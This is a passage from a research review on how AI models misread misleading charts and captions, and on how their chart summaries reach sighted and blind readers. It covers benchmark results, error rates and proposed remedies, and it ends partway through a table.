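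| Misreading the chart | under 1% | Kansas counties with mask mandates had fewer cases. (They had more, but the chart used two different axes.) |

The title "Youth unemployment has risen since 2016" is slanted, but it makes no claim beyond the data. "Youth unemployment has risen since 2016, so young people have never had it harder" is cherry-picking, because it ignores the 2010 bar, which is higher than the other two. "The rate is only 10%, so there is no problem" sets an arbitrary threshold, since the chart doesn't show what rate would be a problem. To catch either error, a model has to check whether the conclusion follows from the data.

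### Separating the caption from the drawing

*When Visuals Aren't the Problem* (Lalai, Shah and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether eight models could identify these errors. It sorted 3,015 pairs of charts and captions into four groups.

| | Sound chart | Misleading chart |
|---|---|---|
| Sound caption | 611 | 1,110 |
| Misleading caption | 793 | 501 |

The 793 pairs in which only the caption misleads are real posts from Lisnic and colleagues' collection. The 1,110 in which only the chart misleads come from the same collection and from r/DataIsUgly, a Reddit forum for bad charts. For the 501 pairs with both problems, the researchers wrote new misleading captions for badly drawn charts. The 611 clean pairs come from r/DataIsBeautiful, another Reddit forum.

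Each model received every pair twice. One prompt defined the seven caption errors and asked which applied, and the other did the same for seven drawing errors. If no error applied, the correct answer was "None".

The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of a model's flags that are right) with recall (the share of real errors that it flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

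Gemini 3 Pro flagged 54% of the cherry-picked captions, and 44% of its cherry-picking flags were right, so its F1 for cherry-picking was 0.48. The table's scores are averages over the error types, with common types weighted more heavily. Exact match is the share of pairs for which a model gave exactly the right list in reply to both prompts. The last two columns show false alarms on the 611 clean pairs, first for either prompt, then for the caption prompt alone.

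| Model | F1, caption errors | F1, drawing errors | Exact match | Clean pairs flagged | Clean captions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 53% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 91% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 96% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 70% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 84% | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 92% | 38% |
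| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 27% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on ChartQA | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 38% | 23% |

All eight models did better on drawing errors than on caption errors, though for Qwen3-VL the difference was tiny. Part of the gap comes from charts with two y-axes, which make up a quarter of the drawing errors and are easy to recognise. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.89 on these charts but only 0.12 on charts with unevenly sized bins. Extra training on chart questions didn't help the smaller Qwen model with either kind of error.

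The paper's text ranks Gemini 3 Pro best overall, with a combined F1 of 0.57, but its table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.59. This difference is too small to rank the two models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's score had a standard deviation of 0.04 over three runs. They differ much more in how often they flag clean pairs.

### Real captions and written ones

The averages combine real captions with ones the researchers wrote, and the models' results on the two differ greatly. Gemini 3 Pro found 79% of the arbitrary thresholds in the researchers' captions but 9% of those in the real posts where the chart was sound. The other four commercial models found over 90% in the researchers' captions and at most 16% in those posts. Perhaps the researchers stated their thresholds openly, whereas people on Twitter often imply one with a word like "only". Gemini 3 Pro's overall F1 of 0.51 for arbitrary thresholds is therefore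 a poor guide to how well it would detect them on social media.

Causal claims don't show this pattern, probably because people usually state a cause explicitly. Gemini 3 Pro found 71% of them in the real posts and 79% in the written captions.

The models did worst on captions that misstate the chart, with F1 scores of 0.10 or less. Gemini 3 Pro found 29% of these captions, but that figure is uncertain because there were only about 26 of them. Only 2% of its flags for this error were correct.

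### Scoring well by flagging everything

Lalai and colleagues also report partial match, which gives credit when a model's list shares at least one entry with the correct list. The models score much higher on this measure, from 0.75 to 0.89.

Suppose the unemployment chart has the caption "The rate rose after 2016 because the government cut training", and the only error is the causal claim. A model that lists all seven types of caption error gets a partial match, even though six of its seven flags are wrong. If it gave the same list for every caption, it would get a partial match on every misleading one, and only the captions without errors would show that it flags errors indiscriminately.

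The combined score is even easier to earn, because a pair counts if the model gets a partial match with either prompt, and a correct "None" counts as a match. On the pairs where only the caption misleads, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named a real caption error 28% of the time, but its combined partial match was 75%, largely because it often answered correctly that the drawing had no errors.

A program could get a high partial-match score by giving the same answer for every pair. If it always listed all 14 errors, it would get a partial match on the 2,404 pairs that contain an error, or 80%. If it always answered "None", it would get a partial match on every pair except the 501 with both problems, or 83%. It would also get an exact match on the 611 clean pairs, or 20% of the total, which is a higher share than seven of the eight models achieved. F1 is the better guide here because always answering "None"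 would give an F1 of zero.

### False alarms

Six of the eight models flagged more than half of the clean pairs. The other two, the small Qwen2.5 models, flagged fewer, mainly because they also flagged fewer errors of most kinds. Qwen2.5-VL-7B found only 12% of the causal claims.

Mislabelled pairs can't explain many of the false alarms, because when two of the researchers rechecked 100 of the clean pairs, they disagreed about only six. Some of the alarms concern matters of taste. Gemini 3 Pro called the design unclear in 30% of the clean pairs, and a reader might sometimes agree. Its false-alarm rate on captions alone was a more tolerable 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 58% of the clean captions for ignoring statistical nuance. Over the whole benchmark, it found nearly every real case of that error, but 95% of its flags for it were wrong.

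False alarms matter more when misleading posts are rare. If 100 of 1,000 posts were misleading and Gemini 3 Pro flagged 53% of the 900 sound ones, it would raise about 480 false alarms. Even if it also flagged all 100 misleading posts, only 17% of the posts it flagged would be misleading. Lalai and colleagues recommend against using current models to moderate charts without human review.

### What the prompt gives away

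The main objection to this test is that its prompt tells the models what to look for. It describes the errors as "ways in which people use captions to spread misinformation" and then lists them. Ordinary users give no such hint, as Mahbub and colleagues point out about earlier tests of this kind. Lalai and colleagues tried a more neutral wording with Gemini 2.5 Pro and got almost the same results, but that prompt still listed the errors and mentioned misinformation.

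In April 2026, Blasilli and Angelini's *True (VIS) Lies* tested 16 models without the list of errors. The models saw 2,336 of Lisnic and colleagues' posts, half of them labelled misleading, and were asked to interpret each chart and decide whether it was misleading. Gemma 3 called 99.7% of the posts misleading. GPT-5.4 flagged 86% of the misleading posts but also about two thirds of the sound ones, so only 56% of its flags were right. Its Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.23, the highest of the 16 models, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

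The labels probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Blasilli and Angelini counted a post as misleading if it had either a reasoning error or a drawing flaw. Of the 2,373 such posts in the full collection, 1,291 contain a reasoning error and the other 1,082 have only a drawing flaw, often with an accurate caption. A model that classifies one of those 1,082 posts as not misleading gets no credit, even though Lisnic and colleagues did not count them as misleading either.

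Blasilli and Angelini describe the models' judgments as unprompted, but they tell the models in the prompt that the chart may contain "distortions, manipulations, or design choices that misrepresent the data". This strong hint may account for many of the false alarms.

Models can err the other way, accepting false claims, when the question doesn't suggest deception. In *MuSciClaims*, Lal, Kashi and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models whether figures from scientific papers supported a claim, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. They created the contradicted claims by altering true ones, for example by changing "high concentration" to "low concentration". GPT-4o recognised 93% of the supported claims but only 23% of the contradicted ones, and it accepted many of the rest as supported. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, recognised 74% of the supported claims and 61% of the contradicted ones.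 These are older models and a different task, so the wording of the question may not be the only reason for the contrast.

Altering the claims could also leave clues in their wording. *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by keeping the original claims and changing the figures or tables instead. The best of the 11 models tested did substantially worse than people.

In *Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging*, Panda (2026) asked an agent based on GPT-5.2 to rate ten flawed charts on standard scales for visual appeal and readability, without hinting that the charts were flawed. Six charts got 5 or 6 out of 7 on every item about ease of understanding, and one got the top mark on every item about visual appeal. This is weak evidence that the agent missed the flaws, because a misleading chart can be attractive and easy to read, and the scales had no item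 for accuracy. The study also included no sound charts for comparison, and the agent rated each chart only once.

A more direct test would give a model a misleading caption, ask for a plain summary, and count how often the summary warns the reader. None of these studies did that. Oamen and colleagues came close by testing false captions, which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly didn't repeat, but a model can leave out a false claim without telling the user that the caption is wrong.

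### Explaining how a chart deceives

A flag is more useful if the model can also identify the error. Blasilli and Angelini asked the models to rate how much each of five techniques contributed to the deception, including the choice of data, the wording, and the way the chart turns values into positions, sizes and colours. Eleven visualization experts rated a sample of the same posts after learning which error each one contained. The experts mostly blamed the way the chart showed the values when the flaw was in the drawing, but put more weight on the choice of data and the wording when the error was in the reasoning.

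When the prompt didn't name the error, most models attributed every error to the choice of data, even truncated axes. When the prompt named it, GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick distinguished drawing flaws from reasoning errors much as the experts did. For most models, naming the error roughly doubled the variation in their ratings across errors. So some models can explain an error someone else has found, but this doesn't show that they could have found it themselves.

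The models' written reasons for calling a post misleading were no more specific. Blasilli and Angelini turned these reasons into vectors and found almost no separation between those for misleading posts and those for sound ones. The reasons grouped by the subject of the chart, such as case numbers in different countries, rather than by the type of error. A model's fluent explanation of why a chart misleads is therefore poor evidence that the chart is misleading.

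People's objections seem to separate misleading charts from accurate ones better than the models' do, at least collectively. *'Yeah, this graph doesn't show that'* (Lisnic, Lex and Kogan, 2024) found that misleading chart posts drew more replies pointing out fallacies and missing caveats than accurate ones did. But those readers chose which posts to answer, while the models had to judge every example.

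## What happens when these readings become summaries for the public?

Many people who read a model's account of a chart never see the chart. A blind reader may have no other access to the data, and a sighted one may read only an assistant's two-sentence answer to a question. That account depends on the title and article the publisher wrote for the chart, on how a model described the chart, and on how that model or another program shortened the description.

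*How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) classifies the problems that can arise along such a path. Its taxonomy draws on 34 earlier papers and 700 real examples from fact-checking sites, research collections and websites that dispute scientific or policy consensus. The six groups cover problems with the data, the analysis, the drawing, the text, the reasoning and the reader's interpretation. The table applies some of the taxonomy's categories to the unemployment chart, which shows rates of 12% in 2010, 9% in 2016 and 10% in 2020.

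| Step | Possible result | Category in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher writes a title | "Youth unemployment has fallen since 2010" | Title slant |
| The publisher writes an article | "The government's training scheme has cut youth unemployment" | Spurious causal inference |
| A model describes the chart | "The rate fell steadily from 12% to 10%" | Inaccurate visual description |
| A program shortens the description | "Youth unemployment is falling" | Scope ambiguity |
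| A reader interprets the summary | "Things are improving, as I thought" | Confirmation bias |

The title is true, but the shortened summary is false because the rate rose after 2016. The summary only changes the tense and leaves out the date.

Fu and colleagues point out that people who repost or remix a chart become authors themselves and can reintroduce errors from earlier stages. A model that summarises a chart does similar work. The researchers did not fully examine this stage, so the taxonomy helps name the problems but doesn't show how often models cause them.

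Of the examples from research collections, 41.9% had a mismatch between the chart and its text, and 23.8% had an error in causal reasoning. Half of these examples were COVID-19 posts from Lisnic and colleagues' collection, and the other half were claims crowd workers had written about real charts, so the percentages aren't rates for published charts in general.

### Which products look at the chart?

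Apps that describe images for blind people process the picture itself. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) lists several, including Be My AI, which ran on GPT-4o at the time. A Gemini model powered descriptions in TalkBack, Google's screen reader. People use such tools for medicine labels, clothes and social media posts, as well as charts and diagrams.

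By November 2026, screen readers and document viewers also offered descriptions of scientific figures, according to *Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (2026). Some descriptions come from a person working with a model, as in *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026). That person can check the description against the figure before a blind student receives it.

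Assistants that summarise reports and papers can receive the charts as well as the text. Claude and Gemini, for example, receive an uploaded PDF as both images and text, so each chart comes with its title, caption and the authors' discussion. If the user pastes in only the text, the model has no chart to read.

AI answers in search and news are harder to classify because readers can't tell from the answer whether the assistant processed the chart. An assistant that finds the ministry's article online could write "youth unemployment has fallen" from the headline alone, or it might have processed the chart as well.

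### Describing a chart without seeing it

A correct number in a summary doesn't prove that the model read the chart. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (Eliza and Rahman, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on describing 102 charts for blind and low-vision users. The models received the image, the accompanying material, or both. This material included data tables, captions and alt text (the written description that a screen reader speaks). For 76 of the charts, a program compared the numbers that the models presented as coming directly from the input with the chart's data.

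When the models already had the accompanying material, adding the image didn't help. The share of matching numbers rose by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and fell by 0.2 for Llama, neither distinguishable from zero, and it fell by 4.8 points for Gemini. The material for these 76 charts contained the data, so the models could find the numbers there. But a newspaper article usually gives only a few of the values, so a model without the image would have to leave the rest out or guess.

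Across all conditions, 77.5% of the numbers matched, but this isn't an accuracy rate. A number counted as a match if it was within 0.5 or 2%, whichever was larger, of any value in the data. On the unemployment chart, "10% in 2016" would count because 10% is the value for 2020. The check could also reject correct numbers. Two models correctly counted 342 penguins in a scatter plot, but the data table had 344 rows, two of which lacked the values needed to plot them.

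The models also labelled each claim as direct, derived or speculative (drawn from general knowledge). In the section on real-world significance, 73.9% of the claims were speculative, compared with 13.8% in the section on context. This is partly because the prompt asked who was affected and what would happen if the trend continued. Nobody independently checked the models' labels. Still, most chart summaries have no such labels, so a reader would see speculation and data stated with the same confidence.

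Eliza and Rahman also told the models that additional information about the chart had been withheld. This didn't consistently make the descriptions more cautious. GPT-5.4's average rating of the available evidence even rose from 1.83 to 2.86 out of 5, although it had received only the same image.

### How often are the descriptions wrong?

*Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* (Islam, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and Claude 3 Haiku. When the models described charts, their false statements were most often about entities, such as a wrong name, and the relations between them. The paper on *MatplotAlt* (2025), a tool that writes alt text for charts, identified 13 types of error in generated descriptions. GPT-4's invented details usually fitted the surrounding text, and some explained a trend with something that didn't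 exist.

*ChartCap* (2025) examined 100 captions by several models and found a wrong maximum or minimum in 20% of cases, an invented axis in 13% and a missing data series in 7%.

*ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 896 charts from scientific papers, most of them in computer science. About two thirds of the images combined several plots. The prompt asked for a description of at least 150 words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the description's statements against the chart.

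| Model | Statements judged correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.1% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 86.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.9% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 81.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73.5% |

A description can contain dozens of statements, so if 5% of statements are wrong, far more than 5% of descriptions can contain an error. The 16 descriptions that the researchers used to choose their judging method had 938 points to check, or about 59 each. If that is typical, a description by GPT-5.4 would contain about three errors and one by Llama 4 Scout about 16. A two-sentence summary contains far fewer claims and could easily have no errors, but if it has one, the reader has little other text that might contradict it.

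The judge was fairly reliable on those 16 descriptions. It found 88% of the errors, and its F1 score of 0.91 implies that about 94% of its flags were right. Because missed errors and false alarms nearly balance, the true error rates should be only slightly higher than those in the table. The comparison between companies is less certain, because a Google model judged Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the researchers tried a second judge only on another measure.

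A description can also be accurate but stress the wrong things. Wang and colleagues found that models often picked out whatever stood out visually, such as the darkest cells in a heatmap, regardless of whether it mattered. The charts' own authors, who wrote 43 descriptions for the study, tended instead to stress the advantages of their methods and give less attention to the rest of the data.

The models in ChartFI described the charts without the authors' text, but an assistant summarising a PDF of a scientific paper has that text too. The text may help the assistant explain the figure better, but the assistant may also copy the authors' emphasis.

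### What gets lost on the way

Shortening an account can remove the words that limit a claim. Elavsky and Bearfield (2025) give an example in *Playing telephone with generative models*, using a version of the children's game telephone. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each described a chart, drew a chart from that description in a new chat, and described the drawing in another new chat.

The original chart compared wage theft in the United States with other kinds of theft. The bar for wage theft was labeled ">19" because the source gave only a lower bound. GPT-4o's version showed 19.1, and Claude's showed 19. Other values in Claude's version also changed, from 5.3 to 5.5 and from 0.34 to 0.5.

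The chart also misprinted "EPI", for the Economic Policy Institute, as "EPF". Both models corrected this without saying so. Later, when asked to describe the chart for a blind person, both wrongly named the source as the "Economic Policy Foundation" and left out important information.

The researchers used a single chart and set out to provoke failures, and they call the result a demonstration rather than an experiment. Redrawing the chart probably caused much of the drift in the values, and ordinary summaries don't involve redrawing. But any summary could lose a ">", because "19" is shorter than "at least 19" with a caveat that the exact figure is unknown. If the unemployment chart had a note about a new definition of unemployment in 2018, a two-sentence summary could easily leave that note out.

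### How reliable are AI answers about the news?

The best evidence on how AI assistants answer news questions comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Professional journalists assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about news and current affairs in 14 languages.

According to the EBU and BBC, 45% of the AI assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for the other three assistants. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports that about 20% of all answers had major accuracy errors, including invented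 details and outdated information.

The assistants seem to have been improving. ASIS, an association of security professionals, compares the study with an earlier one by the BBC, in which 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems. The new figure was 37%, presumably for the BBC's part of the study alone, since the overall figure was 45%. The companies have also released stronger models since October 2025.

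The study rated answers to news questions. An answer could be wrong because the assistant found an old article, even if the assistant would read a chart perfectly. So the 45% can't be combined with the error rates for chart descriptions to estimate how often the public gets a wrong account of a chart. The sourcing errors still matter for charts, because a reader with the wrong source can't look up the original chart.

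A growing number of people get news from AI chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* put the share at 10%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a higher share from a survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. The surveys covered different populations and may have defined AI use differently.

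### Readers who cannot see the chart

Sighted readers who doubt a description can look at the chart, but blind readers usually have to judge it from the text. Chen and colleagues tested how many errors 15 blind or low-vision people who regularly used AI image descriptions could detect this way. The nine images were mostly everyday ones but included graphs. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out anything in the text that was wrong, speculative or a matter of opinion.

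Some images came with one description and others with nine descriptions written by three models. In a third version, a program combined the nine into a text that showed where they agreed and disagreed. Each version appeared 45 times.

| Version | Claims flagged per image | Wrong statements correctly identified, in total | Reliability rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 7 | 5.78 |
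| List of nine descriptions | 2.24 | 42 | 4.76 |
| Combined text showing disagreements | 2.62 | 63 | 3.93 |

With a single description, the participants found only seven wrong statements in 45 attempts, even though they knew they were supposed to look for errors. They would probably find fewer in ordinary use. They also rated the single descriptions as more reliable (5.78) than they had AI descriptions in general before the study (4.56).

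Part of the improvement with several descriptions probably comes from the extra text, since nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one. Participants also mistakenly flagged more correct statements, 17 with the list and 13 with the combined text, compared with 5 with the single description. But indiscriminate suspicion alone can't explain the higher counts, because most of the flags were justified.

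People who saw a single description relied on poor clues to judge its claims. Of their 24 flags, 13 were for a lack of detail and five were for hesitant wording. A confident, detailed error would give neither clue, while a model that honestly wrote "the bar appears to be about 9%" might seem less reliable because of its hedging.

When there were several descriptions, over 90% of the flags were for inconsistencies. *Ten simple rules* likewise recommends comparing different models and asking colleagues. Comparing models can reveal a misread value, because different models often misread a chart in different ways. The comparison would work less well against a slanted title, which could sway every model in the same direction. If all three models followed the title "Youth unemployment has fallen since 2010", all nine descriptions would stress the fall, and their agreement would look like confirmation.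 Nobody tested this, but it follows from how the method works.

Blind readers can have good reasons to trust a description they can't check. Elavsky and Bearfield call this "compelled reliance". If a model is right most of the time, trusting it leads to better decisions overall than distrusting it, but the reader can't tell when it is wrong. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites research in which blind users sometimes treated AI as more authoritative than it was. In another study it cites, blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors when they could explore an image by touch in several layers.

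### Readers who could look but may not

Sighted readers can check a summary only if they find the chart, and most may not try. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This figure is self-reported. The share who check a chart is probably lower, because people can open a link without comparing the summary with a chart halfway down the page.

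Seeing the chart could protect readers from some kinds of slant, and people who get only the summary don't have that protection. Wang and colleagues cite research in which readers tended to discount text that stressed a hard-to-see feature of the chart without further explanation, and to treat the chart's most prominent feature as its main message.

A slanted summary may not change what readers believe, however. In Kong and colleagues' experiments with slanted titles, participants often recalled the title's message as the chart's, but their opinions on refugees and the defence budget didn't measurably change. Those participants had seen the charts, and the titles came from people. A summary from an assistant might persuade readers more because they don't see the competing evidence, or less because they distrust AI.

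### From a caption to a belief

None of these studies tests the whole path from a changed caption, through a model's summary, to a reader's beliefs, but researchers have measured some steps separately. False captions put false details into models' descriptions, and blind readers miss many errors in a single description. A slanted but true title may also make a model's summary one-sided, and that summary may then change the beliefs of someone who hasn't seen the chart, but both steps are still inferences.

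A single experiment could test the whole chain by adding readers to the test of slanted titles suggested earlier:

1. Have several current models write many two-sentence summaries of charts like the unemployment chart, under slanted and neutral titles.
2. Assign readers at random to a title and give each of them one of its summaries. Half also see the chart, with a neutral title.
3. Ask readers for the main message, the direction of the change since 2016, and whether the situation is improving. Blind readers could take part in the group without the chart.

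The experimenters should use randomly chosen summaries, not the most slanted ones, to measure a chart title's typical effect. They should also record which summaries mention only one side. If a title changes readers' beliefs without changing the share of one-sided summaries, it must be affecting readers in some other way, such as through the summaries' tone.

The effect could be small even if both links are real. Suppose that 20% of the summaries under a neutral title mention only the fall, and that a slanted title raises this to 50%. Suppose also that 60% of readers say things are improving after a one-sided summary, compared with 40% after a balanced one. The title then changes the share of readers who say so by

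$$(0.50 - 0.20) \times (0.60 - 0.40) = 0.06$$

or 6 percentage points, from 44% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, the experiment would need about 1,100 readers for each title, and somewhat more if many of them read the same summaries. A study with 100 readers would probably find nothing. But a shift of 6 points could still matter if millions of people read such summaries.

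## What makes a model's reading less dependent on the text?

Researchers have tried to protect a model's reading of a chart by changing what the model receives, hiding loaded words while it reads, telling it which source to trust, and adjusting its attention while it answers. They developed the chart remedies to address misleading chart designs, the effects of naming countries and social groups, or conflicts with the model's memory. None of those experiments included a slanted title or a false caption, so any claim about how well the remedies would work against misleading text is an inference.

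### Answering from a table

Tonglet and colleagues compared six remedies on three mid-sized open models. In the most effective one, the model copies the chart's data into a table, and a text-only language model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers the question from the table alone. An inverted axis can't mislead the text-only model because a table has no axes. In another remedy, Qwen2.5-7B turns the table into plotting code, and the original model answers from the redrawn chart. The plotting software doesn't invert axes or space ticks unevenly unless the code specifies it.

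The table shows the percentage of questions that each model got right.

| Model | Misleading charts: original | Table only | Redrawn | Honest charts: original | Table only | Redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 22.4 | 42.0 | 32.2 | 48.4 | 41.1 | 46.0 |
| Ovis1.6-9B | 24.5 | 39.9 | 39.2 | 56.5 | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 23.8 | 44.1 | 25.9 | 57.3 | 52.4 | 52.4 |

Answering from the extracted table raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on misleading charts by 19.6 points. On honest charts it lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points, because the extracted tables had wrong or missing values. Redrawing the chart clearly helped only two of the models, but its accuracy losses on honest charts were not statistically significant.

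The other four remedies left the misleading chart in place and added a warning, the axis labels, the table, or both the labels and the table. None of them improved accuracy significantly. The warning raised accuracy by at most 4.9 points, even though it named the exact flaw in the chart. The models extracted the axis labels correctly in 20 to 25 of 30 sampled charts, but in at least half of the 30 they extracted the labels correctly and still answered incorrectly.

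Removing the misleading source therefore worked much better than adding information to it. If the same is true of captions, withholding a caption should protect a reading better than warning the model about it. However, a table alone does not protect against text, because the model copies from an image that includes the title, and a false number in the title could end up in the table. A model that receives the table with the caption can also still follow the caption.

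The gains are also hard to interpret because a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, gives the answer. ChartGemma, a small model that extracts tables well but reasons poorly, gained 27.3 points on misleading charts and 23.4 on honest ones, probably mostly because of Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning. GPT-5 mini lost 9.1 points on misleading charts and 20.1 on honest ones, which the researchers attribute to Qwen2.5-7B's weaker reasoning. They didn't have GPT-5 mini answer from its own table, so its result is little evidence of whether strong models could benefit. The three mid-sized models are better evidence for the method, since Qwen2.5-7B did worse than they did on honest charts but better on misleading ones.

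### When the table is wrong

An extraction error passes into every answer that depends on it. Suppose a model reads the unemployment chart as 12%, 11% and 10%, when the bar for 2016 shows 9%. The text-only model will then report that the rate fell steadily, that it was lowest in 2020, and that it dropped by one point after 2016. All three statements are false, but they are consistent, so asking more questions won't expose the mistake.

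Some misleading designs make such errors very likely. InternVL2.5-8B extracted a correct table from 81% of the charts with a truncated axis, but from only 15% of those with an inverted axis, 8% of those with 3D effects and none of the eight with two y-axes. Given two charts of the same data, one with an inverted axis, it extracted one table in which CD shipments rose from 33 to 90 and another in which they fell from 50 to 15. The method is therefore unreliable for inverted axes, which misled most models far more than any other design in VisDeception.

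Part of the measured gain is luck, because a wrong table can also lead to a right answer. In a sample of 30 misleading charts, this happened for 10% to 20% of the questions, depending on which model extracted the table. Typically the correct option was "not enough information", and the text-only model chose it because the table had missing or wrong values.

Two changes to the method had mixed results. When the text-only model reasoned step by step, Qwen2-VL-7B lost almost no accuracy on honest charts, but accuracy on misleading charts didn't improve significantly. DePlot, a small model trained specifically to turn charts into tables, matched InternVL2.5-8B on misleading charts at 44.1%. It reached only 46.0% on honest charts, probably because its training hadn't covered types such as bubble charts and treemaps.

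### Describing the chart before answering

In the VisDeception study, Mahbub and colleagues gave the model a structured description of the chart along with the chart itself and the question. The model first writes this description, recording the chart's values, its type of marks, the properties and ranges of its axes, and whether it is drawn in 3D.

The Deception Score, which measures how much a misleading design increases a model's error, fell in eight of the ten models with the description. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 76%, from 0.099 to 0.024, but it was low to begin with. Across 800 pairs of charts, the improvement adds up to 60 steps on the seven-option answer scale, about the same as correcting 15 reversed trends that were each misread by four steps. GPT-4o's score fell by more, from 0.502 to 0.255, but was still well above Gemini's score without the description. On inverted axes,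 GPT-4o's score fell from 1.97 to 1.35, so most of the problem remained.

The score rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 0.109 to 0.135) and Qwen3-VL-2B (from 0.251 to 0.275). The researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 50 examples and found two causes of failure. Sometimes Flash correctly described an axis as inverted but still based its answer on the slope of the line. In other cases, the description contained a wrong value that the answer relied on.

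Adding a table to the chart did not help the models that Tonglet and colleagues tested. Mahbub and colleagues used mostly newer models, which may make better use of such notes. Their description also has an optional field for "visual warnings". They stress that the prompt doesn't tell the model to look for deception, but the field's name hints that it should.

The Deception Score subtracts the error on faithful charts, so it would also fall if the extra step made a model worse at reading them. The researchers' before-and-after comparison gives only the difference, which doesn't rule this out.

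Whether or not the description improves the score, it lets people check the model's reading. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that a user could inspect the extracted values and axis properties before accepting the model's conclusion.

### Hiding the group's name

A loaded word can't influence the reading of a chart if the model doesn't see it until the reading is finished. Rahman and colleagues built this idea into a pipeline with four steps:

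1. A program replaces the social group named in the request with a placeholder.
2. The model extracts the chart's main pattern and key points without knowing the group.
3. The model writes one account for the named group and one for a contrasting group, using only the extracted facts.
4. A program compares the stance, similarity and sentiment of the two accounts. If they differ too much, a model rewrites both.

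The table gives the average distance between the two accounts, where 0 means they are the same apart from the group names. The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Flash without the masking in step 1 and without the rewriting in step 4.

| Set-up | Race | Income | Age | Gender | Religion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary request | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
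| GPT-4o, full pipeline | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary request | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full pipeline | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no masking | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no rewriting | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The reductions are large, but the pipeline revises its accounts to be more similar, and the researchers also score it on similarity. Similarity is one of the checks in step 4, and the rewriting prompt tells the model to "minimize lexical differences except for the group token". The comparison doesn't measure accuracy, so two copies of one paragraph with only the group name changed would get a perfect score even if the paragraph misread the chart.

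The results without rewriting are better evidence that keeping the name away from the chart helps. Gemini's distance still fell from 0.22 to 0.05 for religion and from 0.19 to 0.07 for immigration status. But for age and gender, the distance was slightly higher than with an ordinary request, so the improvement on those attributes depended on the rewriting. Even without rewriting, the prompt for the accounts specifies simple wording and a set order of evidence, which would make any two accounts more alike.

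The full pipeline did not remove all differences in tone and implied severity, and it takes three or four model calls instead of the one an ordinary request takes. Because it treats the name only as a point of reference, it could also remove differences that real context justifies.

In their 2025 study of countries, Mahbub and colleagues tried a much simpler remedy: they added a sentence to every request saying that the country was working very hard to improve the sector in question. The share of country pairs with significantly different ratings fell in four of the six models, most of all in GPT-4o mini, from 44.5% to 24.2%. It rose in Claude 3 Haiku, from 28.5% to 37.2%, and in Qwen2-VL-7B, from 14.6% to 20.6%.

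This remedy counters one slant with another. The added sentence gives no evidence about the country, and it could narrow the gap between countries by making every account more favourable. With the sentence, GPT-4o mini called the poverty chart a "positive situation" for South Sudan. That is reasonable because poverty had fallen, but on a chart of rising deaths the same sentence could lead to an account that hides bad news.

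### Telling the model which source to trust

An instruction is the easiest remedy to try. Lee and colleagues tested two on CVLAT, their set of charts that contradict well-known facts. They told the models either to treat the chart as the truth or to put known facts first if the two conflicted. The table shows the effect on seven of the 15 models, using the index that runs from −1 (always memory) to 1 (always the chart).

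| Model | No instruction | Told to follow the chart | Told to follow known facts |
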